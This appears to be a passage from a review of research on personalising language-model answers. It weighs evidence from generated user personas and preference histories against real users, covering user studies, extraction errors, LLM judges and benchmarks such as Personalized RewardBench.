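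Real users may be much less consistent than the finished personas. If someone picks an answer with probability p on each occasion, two choices agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 68% of their choices, which corresponds to a split of about 80 to 20 and an entropy of 0.50. The comparison is rough because the questions were different and the calculation ignores ties. Participants were more consistent when they had strong views, repeating 74% of choices they had first rated as much better and 59% of those they had rated as slightly better.

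#### The user study

Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people online, evenly split by gender and continent, for a study with 11 questions. Participants first chose between pairs of answers, and these choices served as the student model's examples. They then compared the student's personalised answers to new questions with answers from another model, without knowing which was which. They preferred the personalised answer to the original Llama 3.2 3B's answer 68% of the time, and to that of a version fine-tuned on answers from the same dataset 72% of the time.

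This is good evidence that training on generated users can produce answers that real people like, but the benefit was smaller than in the simulated tests. When a language model chose on behalf of the personas, the student beat the original Llama model 83% of the time, or 90% when the student first wrote a description of the user.

The study also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from personalization. In the simulated tests, a student trained with a similar method, apparently without any examples from the individual user, beat the original model 72% of the time. The participants may therefore have preferred the student's answers partly because they were better for everyone. A stronger test would give some participants answers based on a different person's choices. Including a student trained on real people's choices would also help measure how much performance is lost by training on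 generated data instead. The questions were mostly harmless requests for recommendations, so the results may not extend to preferences about health or money.

### Comparing results on generated and real histories

No study appears to have compared how well the same models follow preferences in matched sets of generated and real preference histories. *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* tests its method on both generated conversations and a real-world test set. But the two sets aren't matched, and a language model assigns the personalization scores by comparing each answer with a user profile.

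Zhang and colleagues come closest, although they tested whether a model could identify facts about users, which is only the first step in following a preference. They ran Llama 3.3 70B on conversations from 47 WildChat users and 30 synthetic users, ten each from PrefEval, *CUPID* and a third dataset, PersonaLens. Three people judged whether the conversations supported the attributes the model extracted. The share of attributes they considered wrong or doubtful was 22 percentage points higher for the real conversations than for the synthetic ones.

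GPT-5.4 sorted the doubtful cases by cause. Just over half were overgeneralizations, such as concluding from one translation request that a user is learning French. Another 16% attributed details of the task to the user, such as five years of marketing experience mentioned in a fictional cover letter. Generated conversations give the model fewer chances to make these errors because they are written to reveal something about the user. The annotators agreed with one another only modestly, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

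People and models also disagree about which preferences matter for a query. Five models marked 40% to 60% of attributes as relevant to a new request, while human annotators marked 20%. The models agreed with one another more than the annotators did, and much more than the models agreed with the annotators. Using several models to check whether a generated query fits its preference may therefore let through pairs that most users would consider unrelated.

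Language models are also unreliable substitutes for users when grading answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, when users clearly preferred one of two answers, a model with access to their stored information predicted which one only 60% of the time, compared with 73% for a small model trained on other users' choices. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) studied personalised research reports and found that real users raised problems that earlier tests without users had missed. Four language models acting as judges predicted the users' satisfaction no better than always guessing the more common answer.

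### Why developers still use generated preferences

With generated histories, as in *CUPID* and RealPref, developers can control the difficulty and check that every preference can be inferred. Generated tests are therefore useful for finding what an assistant can't do, even if the scores don't predict how often it will satisfy real users.

For RealPref, Guo and colleagues give privacy as another reason. They also acknowledge that real users' long-term behaviour is complex and hard to reproduce.

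Rewriting real data could ease this trade-off. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues put 108 kinds of personal information, such as identity numbers, into over 20,000 generated sentences. Gemini 1.5 Pro removed 99% of it, compared with 53% for a commercial detection service. But this may not be enough for preferences, because a rare illness and a home town can identify someone even without a name. The researchers leave to future work the problem of private facts that a reader could infer by combining details.

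Developers can also combine real histories with generated answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses real users' questions and histories, along with criteria for what each user wanted from an answer. For each of 2,830 questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the criteria and one that avoided them. Human annotators rated the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the criteria and the second kind about 1.5. The second kind also scored slightly lower on general quality, so a judge could sometimes pick the right answer without considering the user.

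Gemini 3 Flash was also the best of the models tested at choosing between the answers, scoring 72% to 76% depending on the subject. Some of its lead may be self-bias, since it had written the answers.
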